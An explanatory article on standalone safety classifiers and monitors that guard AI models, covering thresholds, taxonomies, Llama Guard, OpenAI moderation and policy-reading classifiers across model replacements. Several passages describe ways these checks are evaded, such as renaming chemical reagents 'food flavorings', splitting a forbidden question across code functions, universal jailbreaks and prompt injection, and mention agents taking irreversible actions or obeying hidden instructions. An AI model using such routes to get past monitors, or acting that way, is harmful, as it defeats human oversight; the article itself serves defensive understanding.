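# Standalone safety classifiers and the successive models they guard

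## What a standalone safety classifier does, and what a new model changes

A standalone safety classifier is a separate model that judges whether the inputs or outputs of another AI model, called the guarded model, are harmful. It works only from the text or images that pass between the user and the guarded model, without access to the guarded model's internals. Openly released classifiers are usually dedicated language models that take a prompt, and optionally the response to it, and return a verdict. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts the size of current models of this kind at 1 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), though Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion.

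A safety classifier can outlive several of the models it guards. OpenAI's current developer guide pairs the company's moderation model with gpt-6.2-astra, but the moderation model in service in June 2026 was still the September 2024 version, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Guarded models change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by September its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* described the safeguards of two further models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Whether a classifier still works with the newest model depends on how its developers built it and on what the new model does differently.

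### One exchange through a guarded system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that has all the usual steps. An input classifier reads only the user's prompt and scores it. If the score is too high, the system blocks the request. Otherwise the guarded model generates its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, while an output classifier reads only the response. After each token, the output classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the whole response will be harmful. If that estimate passes a set value, the system stops the response.

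The system can fail to stop a response even when the classifier correctly flags it. The researchers paid outsiders for red-teaming (organised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to test it), and one participant seemed to have beaten the classifiers completely. In fact, a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the text.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives two reasons to check the output even when the prompt has passed. The prompt may contain a jailbreak, a way of prompting past a model's safeguards, that the input classifier missed. Or the response to an innocent request may drift into operational detail that nobody could have foreseen from the request alone. But a classifier that reads only the output can miss harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes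 attackers who told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the response look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the instruction. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt.

Products differ in when they check content and what they check. OpenAI's moderation scores for a streamed response arrive only once the response is complete, so to block harmful text, an application has to hold the response back until then. The same service checks the arguments and results of tool calls (the model's requests to outside software) but not the tools' names and descriptions. Anthropic's classifiers for its newest models check everything the guarded model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so a document the user never opened can trigger a block.

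A flagged request is not always refused. OpenAI lets the application's developer decide how to respond to a flag, such as by filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer or acting against the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a gentler option, in which a flag for suspected spam or malware causes the system to insert extra instructions that steer the model's answer. Anthropic also uses fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious items to one that needs more, so a flag at the first stage causes only a short delay for the user.

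### Refusals in the weights and a layer outside them

Guarded models refuse some requests without any classifier. Developers train this behaviour into the model's weights, where it is mixed in with everything else the model has learned. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a programmer who uses that model gets the same status code for both kinds of refusal, but a separate field names the classifier responsible, if there was one. The classifiers it can name cover offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

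A standalone classifier can add a good deal of protection. When Sharma and colleagues ran jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, all kept out of the training data, the model alone refused 14% and with classifiers it refused over 95%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the same improvement as a fall in successful attempts from 86% to 4.4%. These are the developer's own figures, on a prepared set of attacks, and a determined person adapts to the defence. The greater worry is a universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden questions in a domain, and only red-teaming gives much evidence about that risk.

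How much a classifier adds also depends on the model it guards. Catching a harmful request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) sorted harmful requests by whether the guarded model answered them. Every classifier he tested caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, seemingly because indirect wording makes harmful requests harder for both the classifier and the model to recognize. The same classifier could therefore be nearly redundant for one model and badly needed for another.

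Developers want a separate safety classifier mainly because they can change it without changing the assistant. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open input classifier, describes the advantage as being able to update, calibrate, monitor and deploy the safety layer independently of the assistant. Updating a classifier is less work than changing refusals in the assistant's weights, which requires training the assistant further and then checking that nothing else has got worse. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company updated the biology classifier for Fable 5 on 6 August 2026, two months after the model's release, and kept the model in service.

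Separate policies also let a developer begin cautiously. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company often puts a new model under stricter policies at first and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use. In some launches, the models that apply those policies used up to 16% of all the computing power. The policy behind a classifier may be a taxonomy, which is a fixed list of harm categories that the classifier has learned to recognise; a document that the classifier reads each time it runs; or a constitution, which here means written rules on allowed and forbidden content from which developers generate the classifier's training data.

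All of this assumes that whoever runs the guarded model also runs the classifier. A company that serves a model from its own computers can ensure this, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier. In its model card for the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI acknowledges that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access, and that businesses will in some contexts have to build their own safeguards to match those of its hosted products. A standalone classifier can protect honest deployers of an open model and their users, but it can't stop an attacker from misusing a private copy.

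### Scores, thresholds and the rarity of harm

Most classifiers produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher number means that the classifier rates harm as more likely. The classifier flags an exchange if its score is at or above a set threshold. The true-positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, so catching more harm generally means flagging more harmless items, which annoys more users. The pair of rates at the chosen threshold is the classifier's operating point.

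Developers often set the threshold from ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues chose theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the first stage of their cascade, which takes little compute, they instead set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, and about 10% of traffic then went on to the second stage. A threshold set either way may produce different rates on other data.

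A false-positive rate as low as 0.1% is worth aiming for because, when harmful exchanges are rare, false flags can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a classifier has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 95 of the harmful exchanges but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

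On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the same classifier would look nearly perfect, with 99.9% of its flags correct. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, addresses this problem by also calculating the share of correct flags for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of items are harmful. Even the lowest of these rates is a hundred times the rate in the example.

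The numbers in the example are realistic. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the flag rate of a later system to 0.05%, or 500 per million. They measured it in a shadow deployment, running the classifier on real traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. At these levels, even a small increase in the false-positive rate matters. If the rate in the example rose from 0.1% to 0.4% after a change of guarded model, wrongful flags would grow from about 1,000 to about 4,000, and only about 2% of all flags would be correct.

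Many papers report AUROC, a single figure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect ranking gets 1 and random scoring gets 0.5. It equals the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. A deployed classifier uses only the far left of that curve, where the false-positive rate is very low. False-positive rates from 0 to 0.1% span a thousandth of the curve's width, so they can add at most 0.001 to the area. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, one of two classifiers with AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.991 might therefore catch most harmful exchanges while the other catches hardly any. Karne's results show a milder version of this. Most of the classifiers kept an AUROC above 0.85 but, at a 1% false-positive rate, missed many of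 the requests that the guarded model went on to answer.

### What a model replacement changes

When a developer replaces the guarded model, the classifier's weights stay the same. However, the replacement can change the prompts users send, the style and form of the outputs, the guarded model's internal activations, and how much harm an answer can do if the classifier misses it.

Users bring different work to a more capable model and attackers try different attacks on it, so a classifier may receive data that differs from the data it was trained on. This problem is called distribution shift. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe an attack that scatters a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asks the model to piece it together. The attack is useful only if the model can reassemble the question and still answer it well. Two attacks of this kind reduced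 Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A successor that lost less accuracy under the same disguise would presumably attract more such prompts, although the researchers did not test that.

A new model's outputs also change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to harm. It may write longer answers, do more of its work through tool calls, or decline requests differently. OpenAI warns in its guide that a refusal can trigger the moderation model if it discusses the harmful subject. A new model that carefully explains its refusals could therefore cause more false positives than a predecessor that declined in one sentence. The output classifier built by Sharma and colleagues had some mismatch with the guarded model even before any replacement, because they trained it largely on responses from a model without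 refusal training rather than on the guarded model's everyday answers. New prompts and outputs affect every text classifier, but one that reads only prompts is exposed to the new model's style only when the conversation includes earlier answers.

Internal activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt and generating a response. A text classifier does not use them, whereas a probe is a small classifier that takes the guarded model's activations as its only input. Replacing the guarded model therefore changes the probe's input even when the conversation is identical, because the new network computes different activations.

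The harm of a missed answer can grow while the text stays the same. In the example above, the classifier misses 5 harmful exchanges in a million. If the new model's answers are more useful to someone building a weapon, those 5 misses do more damage, even though the true-positive and false-positive rates haven't changed. This affects the policy behind a classifier, whatever the classifier reads. Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long biology research tasks that worry it most, and kept its biology safeguards similar to those of the older Opus 4.8. For Opus 5.5, which is stronger in biology, it introduced classifiers like those of Fable 5. The same dual-use question about virology, one with both peaceful and harmful applications, may now be answered by Opus 5 but blocked on Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly judges the company's protections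 as a whole by whether they are sufficient for the particular model's capabilities and the access people have to it.

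## Classifiers trained on a fixed list of harms

Many safety classifiers start from a taxonomy of harms. Developers define each category, with examples of text that does and doesn't belong in it, and people label thousands of texts according to those definitions. The developers then fine-tune a pretrained language model, training it further on the labelled texts so that it produces judgements instead of ordinary prose. It outputs either a separate score for each category, as OpenAI's moderation models do, or a short written verdict, as Meta's Llama Guard does. In both cases the classifier's weights encode the categories, so adding a new one normally requires new labels and more training.

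### OpenAI's moderation model of 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the classifier that OpenAI's moderation endpoint used at the time to score text sent by developers. Its taxonomy had five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Subcategories marked degrees of severity, and some marked content that only resembles harm, such as sex education or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. The classifier gave eight scores, one for each main category and one for each of the three most severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence.

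The researchers started from a small GPT model and replaced its final layer with eight small networks, one per category. Each produces its own score, so a text can score high in several categories at once. A single shared layer with eight outputs worked less well, because training on one category interfered with the others.

Finding enough harmful text to label was harder. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about four cases of the first and two of the second. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help people choose what to label next. The team ran the classifier on a large random sample of production traffic, then labeled a mixture of random texts, texts that scored high in some category, and texts that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was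 least certain. They then retrained the classifier and repeated the process.

The researchers compared this loop with random sampling. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 production samples in each of three rounds. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones, and the resulting classifier improved more in every category. However, if the classifier confidently scores a new kind of harmful text as harmless, the loop can send that text to labellers only through the random part of the sample, where it will be rare.

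### Public data and real traffic

Markov and colleagues encountered distribution shift even before they had a new model to guard. Classifiers trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's own traffic. The public texts were mostly short and came from places such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while production prompts were much longer and often included worked examples for the model to follow.

One remedy they tried needs no labels for the production traffic. They trained a second small network, called a critic, to tell public texts from production texts using the classifier's internal representation of each. At the same time, they trained the classifier to detect harm and to make the critic fail, which pushes it towards features that are similar in both kinds of text. Training minimises the ordinary classification error plus 0.01 times the largest difference the critic can produce between its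 average scores for the two groups.

They measured the results by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall. A perfect classifier gets 1, and random scoring gets roughly the share of harmful items in the test set. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC therefore depends on how rare harm is, so AUPRCs from different test sets are not directly comparable.

On production traffic, a classifier trained only on public data reached an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm, and adding the critic raised this to 0.281. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples without the critic raised it only to 0.086. When the researchers also added 60,000 labelled production samples, the score rose to 0.621, and the critic then increased it only to 0.632. For hate, adding the critic to the same data lowered the score slightly, from 0.843 to 0.818. Labelled production samples therefore improved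 the classifier far more than the critic did. The same is probably true when a new guarded model changes the traffic, although this experiment compared public text with production text, not traffic from different models.

The taxonomy mattered as much as the style of the text. OpenAI's researchers compared their classifier with Perspective API, an existing service for rating toxic comments. On OpenAI's public test set, labelled by OpenAI's own definitions, their classifier led by 0.797 to 0.691 for hate and by 0.737 to 0.520 for violence. On a dataset from Jigsaw, the group that makes Perspective, Perspective led by 0.749 to 0.614 for threats. Each classifier did best where the test labels followed the definitions it was trained on. Some of the categories matched only approximately, which is part of the same problem.

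### The moderation endpoint since 2022

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (September 2024) introduced a replacement for the text-only classifiers. The new model is based on GPT-4o, accepts images as well as text, and is more accurate, especially outside English. The earlier classifier was weak in other languages because they made up only about 5% of its training samples in 2022. OpenAI's *text-moderation* page now lists the old model as the previous generation, and the company ended access to its text-moderation models in October 2025. Developers who depended on them had to switch whether or not the model they were guarding had changed.

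The taxonomy grew from eight categories in 2022 to eleven by late 2023 and thirteen now. The latest two cover advice on committing illicit acts, with and without violence or weapons. Only six of the thirteen categories apply to images, and they concern sexual content, violence and self-harm. For an image sent without text, the service returns a score of 0 in the other seven, including hate and sexual content involving minors, because the classifier does not check images for those categories.

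OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet for the September 2024 snapshot gives AUPRCs on text that range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It refers to the same public test data as the 2022 paper, so the two sets of scores are roughly comparable. AUPRC rose from 0.619 to 0.832 for harassment and from 0.606 to 0.822 for graphic violence, but barely changed for hate (0.797 to 0.790). OpenAI ran these evaluations when it released the snapshot and states that they do not cover more recent datasets or models, so they don't show how well the classifier judges text written by a model from 2026.

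Meanwhile OpenAI has changed the guarded model in its guide, *Moderation*, from gpt-5.6 to gpt-6.2-astra. The request that a developer's program sends is otherwise the same and still names the classifier "omni-moderation-latest". That name is an alias, however. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind it and warns that policies built on the category scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference also lists a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. An application that uses the dated name should get stable scores from an aging classifier, while the alias may provide a better classifier whose scores no longer suit the application's thresholds.

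### Llama Guard and its editable prompt

Meta instead released an open-weight classifier, which developers can run themselves. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses and kept the rest for testing. They took the prompts from an Anthropic dataset, had an internal Llama model write both cooperative answers and refusals, and had Meta's red team label the results under six categories. Some categories had few prompts, such as suicide and self-harm with 89 and guns and illegal weapons with 166.

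Llama Guard generates its verdict as text. Its prompt contains an instruction, the list of categories, the conversation, and a statement of whether to judge the user's message or the model's response. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. Developers can still set a threshold by using the probability of the first word as a score. When Llama Guard judges a response, it also receives the user's message, so it is an exchange classifier in that role.

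Llama Guard's categories are in its prompt, so a developer can edit them without retraining. Inan and colleagues trained it for this by removing categories at random. If they removed the category that a harmful text violated, they changed the text's label to "safe", so the correct label depended on both the list and the text. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.837 with its original categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt. Adding a few examples of each category raised this to 0.872. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856.

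Those figures measure only whether a text is classified correctly as harmful or not. Scores for individual categories were lower because Llama Guard had not learned some of the distinctions in OpenAI's list, such as the one between hate and hate that calls for violence. Rewording the prompt helps most when the training data covered the same harm under another name. A category missing from training can leave a serious gap. OpenAI's 2023 service had no category for guns and illegal weapons, and it scored 0.035 on prompts about them, while Llama Guard scored 0.798. OpenAI's later gpt-oss-safeguard has no fixed list and takes a written policy each time it runs.

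A classifier trained on one taxonomy can be adapted to another with less data. When fine-tuned on ToxicChat, a dataset with its own definition of toxicity, Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on all of it.

### From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4

Each later version came with a new generation of Llama models.

| Version | Base model | Categories | Languages | Input | Released with |
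|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Llama 2 7B | 6 | English | Text | No new model (Llama 2 came out five months earlier) |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | Llama 3 8B | 11 | English | Text | Llama 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | English and seven others | Text | Llama 3.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 11B-vision (2024) | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 13 | English | Text with one image | Llama 3.2 |
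| Llama Guard 4 12B (2025) | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | 14 | English and seven others | Text with several images | Llama 4 |

With Llama Guard 2, Meta replaced its own list with one based on the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The list now has thirteen categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice (financial, medical or legal), privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Meta added a fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, for models that can run code. It covers attempts to overload the computer or escape the closed environment where the code runs.

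Old labels do not map neatly onto the newer taxonomy. The 2023 category "guns and illegal weapons" included both homemade firearms and biological weapons, but the newer taxonomy lists unlicensed firearms under non-violent crimes and has a separate category for weapons of mass destruction. The definition of an unsafe reply about self-harm also changed. Under the 2023 rules, if a user expressed an intent to harm themselves, even a supportive reply was a violation if it lacked links to health resources. The newer definition covers only replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. A classifier trained on the old rule would still flag supportive replies without links, and someone would have to relabel such examples before training a new classifier.

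Llama Guard 4 followed on 29 April 2025, according to Hugging Face (2025). Meta wanted to build it from Llama 4 Scout, but Scout uses a mixture-of-experts architecture, which makes a model large to store. An ordinary "dense" network passes every token through the same feedforward block in each layer. Scout's mixture-of-experts layers instead each have one shared expert, which processes every token, and sixteen routed experts. A small component called the router selects from the routed experts for each token.

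According to Meta's model card, in a copy on Hugging Face, the company shrank this model by deleting all sixteen routed experts and the router from each mixture-of-experts layer. It kept the shared expert, whose weights became an ordinary feedforward block. This left a dense model of 12 billion parameters that fits on one graphics processor. Without further pretraining, Meta fine-tuned the model on the combined data of the two Llama Guard 3 models, plus more multilingual examples and examples containing several images, with about three text-only items for each item with images. The fine-tuning therefore had to teach the safety task and also repair whatever the deletion had damaged. Meta reports no comparison with an unpruned Scout, so how the pruning affected performance is unknown.

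In Meta's in-house tests of output filtering, Llama Guard 4 improved on its predecessors mainly when images were involved. The table below compares it with the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 for text and the vision version for images. The Llama Guard 3 figures were calculated by subtracting the differences Meta reports from Llama Guard 4's scores.

| Test | Llama Guard 3: recall | Llama Guard 3: false-positive rate | Llama Guard 4: recall | Llama Guard 4: false-positive rate |
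|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 65% | 14% | 69% | 11% |
| Seven other languages | 45% | 4% | 43% | 3% |
| One image | 31% | 9% | 41% | 9% |
| Several images | 41% | 10% | 61% | 9% |

These results are modest, given that the developer tested the classifier on its own taxonomy. The false-positive rate of 11% is more than a hundred times the 0.1% at which Anthropic set its threshold for ordinary conversations. The rate may be far lower on ordinary traffic than on Meta's test set, but a deployer would have to measure it. In the seven other languages, the classifier missed more than half of the harmful outputs.

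### What made an old version unusable

Meta released these versions for four reasons: a changed taxonomy, a new type of input, more languages and a newer base model. Only the new type of input stopped an old version from working, and only for that input. Llama Guard 3 8B cannot process images, so rewording its prompt could not have adapted it when Llama 3.2 added image understanding. It could still classify the text of the same conversation, but it would miss a harmless-looking question about a harmful picture.

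The change from one image to several had a less drastic effect. Llama Guard 3 11B-vision accepts only one image, so Meta gave it the last one in the multi-image test. It still caught 41% of the harmful outputs, compared with 61% for Llama Guard 4.

Older classifiers also lacked categories that were added to later taxonomies. Llama Guard 3 gained its code interpreter category because the models it guarded could now use tools. An older version would still have caught hate and violence, and a developer could have added the missing category to its prompt, with uncertain results. The case for retraining is stronger when the definition of an existing category changes, because the old classifier then confidently applies the outdated definition.

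Classifiers cover languages to varying degrees. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the first Llama Guard only on English and did not guarantee its performance in other languages, but it would still have returned verdicts on French or Thai text, which makes the gap in coverage easy to overlook. Official support for a language doesn't close the gap either, as Llama Guard 4's 43% recall shows.

The release of a newer base model was the weakest reason to replace a classifier that still worked. Llama Guard 4 shares its tokenizer and image encoder with the Llama 4 models, but this is a convenience for developers, not a requirement. In its documentation, Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for the 8B and 11B versions of Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3 models, so a classifier does not have to belong to the same generation as the model it guards. Meta also still recommends the small Llama Guard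 3 1B for phones and similar devices, because a 12-billion-parameter model would be too large for them. Separate tests are needed to show whether these classifiers work equally well on the outputs of unrelated models.

A newer base model brings newer knowledge, which some categories need. Meta warns that recognising defamation, copyright violations and false claims about voting procedures may require up-to-date factual knowledge that Llama Guard 4 lacks. Because facts such as election dates change, a classifier can go out of date in these categories even if the guarded model stays the same.

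### No Llama Guard for Muse

Meta's 2026 models belong to a new family called Muse, and the company does not appear to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4 for it. The clearest example is Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced its release on 10 August. In the model card, on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, Meta strongly recommends deploying the model with "additional guardrails". Meta tested the model with safeguards that filter prompts and responses, but the card does not name a specific classifier. The release does not include one either, as its files are the full model, compressed versions of it, an image encoder, and a small network that speeds up generation.

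A deployer could put Llama Guard 4 in front of Muse Glimmer, since both handle text and images, but the gaps would resemble the earlier ones. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on more than 100 languages, while Llama Guard 4 officially covers eight. Muse Glimmer can also take a video as a series of frames. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 mostly on prompts with about three images and warns that its performance may vary with many more.

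The largest gap is in the taxonomy. Llama Guard 4's fourteen categories describe harmful content, and only one, code interpreter abuse, concerns tools. Meta designed Muse Glimmer as an agent that calls tools and carries out long tasks on the user's computer. The risks Meta assessed for it include taking irreversible actions without confirmation, overstepping the limits of its assigned environment, and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document. An agent may delete the wrong files without ever producing a harmful sentence. In one of Meta's tests of hidden instructions, 28.4% of the attacks succeeded. For these attacks, Meta offers a separate classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, which it released alongside Llama Guard 4 and more than a year before Muse Glimmer.

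## Classifiers that read the policy when they run

Developers can train a classifier to read a written policy with each item and work out what the policy implies. They can then change a rule by editing the policy, without relabelling data and retraining the classifier. Llama Guard's editable list of categories was a step in this direction, but the model gives its verdict without first reasoning about the list.

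OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is an open-weight classifier that works from a written policy. It accepts only text and comes in two sizes, about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI fine-tuned both from its gpt-oss models, using an approach it developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. To train that tool, OpenAI had a model label content under written policies and rewarded it when its judgements matched those of human experts.

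### A policy for a houseplant forum

A developer puts the policy in the system message, where a chatbot's standing instructions would normally go, and the item to classify in the user's message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few labelled examples close to the boundary. An invented policy for a forum where people swap houseplants might look like this:

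- **Instructions:** Return 1 if the post breaks the rule against selling, and 0 if it does not.
- **Definitions:** "Selling" means asking for money in return for a plant, a cutting or seeds.
- **Violates (1):** Posts that name a price for a plant or invite offers.
- **Safe (0):** Posts that offer a swap or a gift. Members may ask the recipient to pay the postage.
- **Examples:** "Monstera, £15, collection only" is 1. "Aloe pups, free if you collect" is 0.

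Suppose a member writes, "Three spider plant cuttings need a home. I just ask £4 for the stamps." The classifier should return 0 because the requested money covers only postage. If the moderators later discover that members are hiding sales in inflated postage, they can delete the policy's sentence about postage and forbid all requests for money. The same classifier should then return 1 for the same post.

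Developers adjust these classifiers partly by rewording the policy, where they would change a threshold in other classifiers. In the guide's simplest format, the output is 0 or 1, so a developer who gets too many false flags has no score to apply a threshold to and must rewrite the criteria. OpenAI advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict. Early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the classifier can give reasonable results with about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt makes it slightly less accurate.

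The classifier also writes out its reasoning, which can help a moderator see why it flagged a post. However, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. The reasoning may still help a developer find the cause of an error, but it doesn't prove that the verdict follows from the policy.

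### Accuracy and its price

OpenAI compared the two classifiers with Safety Reasoner, with the gpt-oss models they came from, and with gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
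| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% accuracy is low partly because the test is strict. The model receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the verdict under every policy matches the reference label. With ten policies and independent errors, a classifier that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score 46.3%. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so nobody can work out the accuracy on a single policy from this figure. The figure also combines missed violations with false flags, and a developer would need to know the rate of each before letting the classifier block anything.

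On this test, training a model to apply policies mattered more than its size. That training added 13.8 points to gpt-oss-120b's score, while moving from the 20-billion-parameter to the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard added only 2.7. Even the smaller version scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking. But OpenAI ran the test on its own internal data, and the benefit of training may be smaller for policies written elsewhere.

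The models perform more similarly on the two public datasets, and gpt-5-thinking does better than gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat. For the 2022 moderation set, OpenAI used its current internal policies but edited one to account for changes since then.

OpenAI gives two reasons not to use gpt-oss-safeguard for everything. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. Reasoning also takes time and computing power. Within OpenAI, smaller classifiers therefore select the content that Safety Reasoner checks. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs asynchronously so that users don't have to wait for it, but they may then see part of a harmful response before the system intervenes.

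An attacker can also address instructions to the classifier, because the text under review shares a prompt with the policy. OpenAI tested resistance to such instructions in an ordinary chat setting, where a user tried to make the model write "access granted" against the system message. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for gpt-oss-120b. The smaller classifier resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b. The extra training seems to have made the models easier to hijack, and OpenAI doesn't know why. It did not repeat the test during classification, so it is unknown how often hidden instructions would change a verdict.

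### The biology safeguard of ChatGPT agent

In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user, OpenAI described a two-step safeguard against biological misuse. A fast topic classifier first decided whether a text concerned biology. If it did, a reasoning classifier placed the text in a taxonomy of biological threats, and the system used the result to decide whether the user could see the text. The most serious category was help with weaponization. Next came high-risk dual use, such as practical help with modifying or growing a virus, which could serve vaccine research or an attack. Low-risk dual use covered general explanations that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work. The safeguard covered all of the product's traffic, checking the user's messages, calls to external tools and the final output.

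OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. On test data resembling production traffic, it had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. About a quarter of the content it passed on was therefore unrelated to biology, which wasted computing power but did not in itself block anyone. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately hard test set. That set included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use, all labelled by biology experts. The two recall figures come from different test sets, so multiplying them would not give the recall of the whole system. But content that the topic classifier misses never reaches the monitor, so improving the policy would not help catch it.

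This division of work makes the safeguard easier to keep when the guarded model changes. What the model can do affects how much help is too dangerous to give, but not whether a text concerns biology. OpenAI can revise the limit on help in the taxonomy.

Weaknesses can also persist when the model changes. The UK AI Security Institute began testing an earlier version of these safeguards on OpenAI's o3 model. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI then patched all seven. The attacks had to get past the models' own refusals as well as the monitor, so the two systems may have shared weaknesses besides those in the monitor.

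### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has kept the basic design for more than a year. It used Safety Reasoner with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes safeguards similar to those of earlier models in the series, with new protections for cybersecurity. The three models in the next family differed in ability, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards adapted to each. When OpenAI released updated versions of two of them in August 2026, it kept the July safeguards.

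OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives enough detail for a comparison with the original design.

| Part of the safeguard | ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Biology | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| Topic check | One fast classifier | Updated classifiers from earlier models, plus classifiers that read Astra's activations |
| Passed on when | The classifier flags the text | Any of the classifiers flags the text |
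| Detailed check | Reasoning monitor that applies a threat taxonomy | Reasoning monitor "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard" that applies a threat taxonomy |

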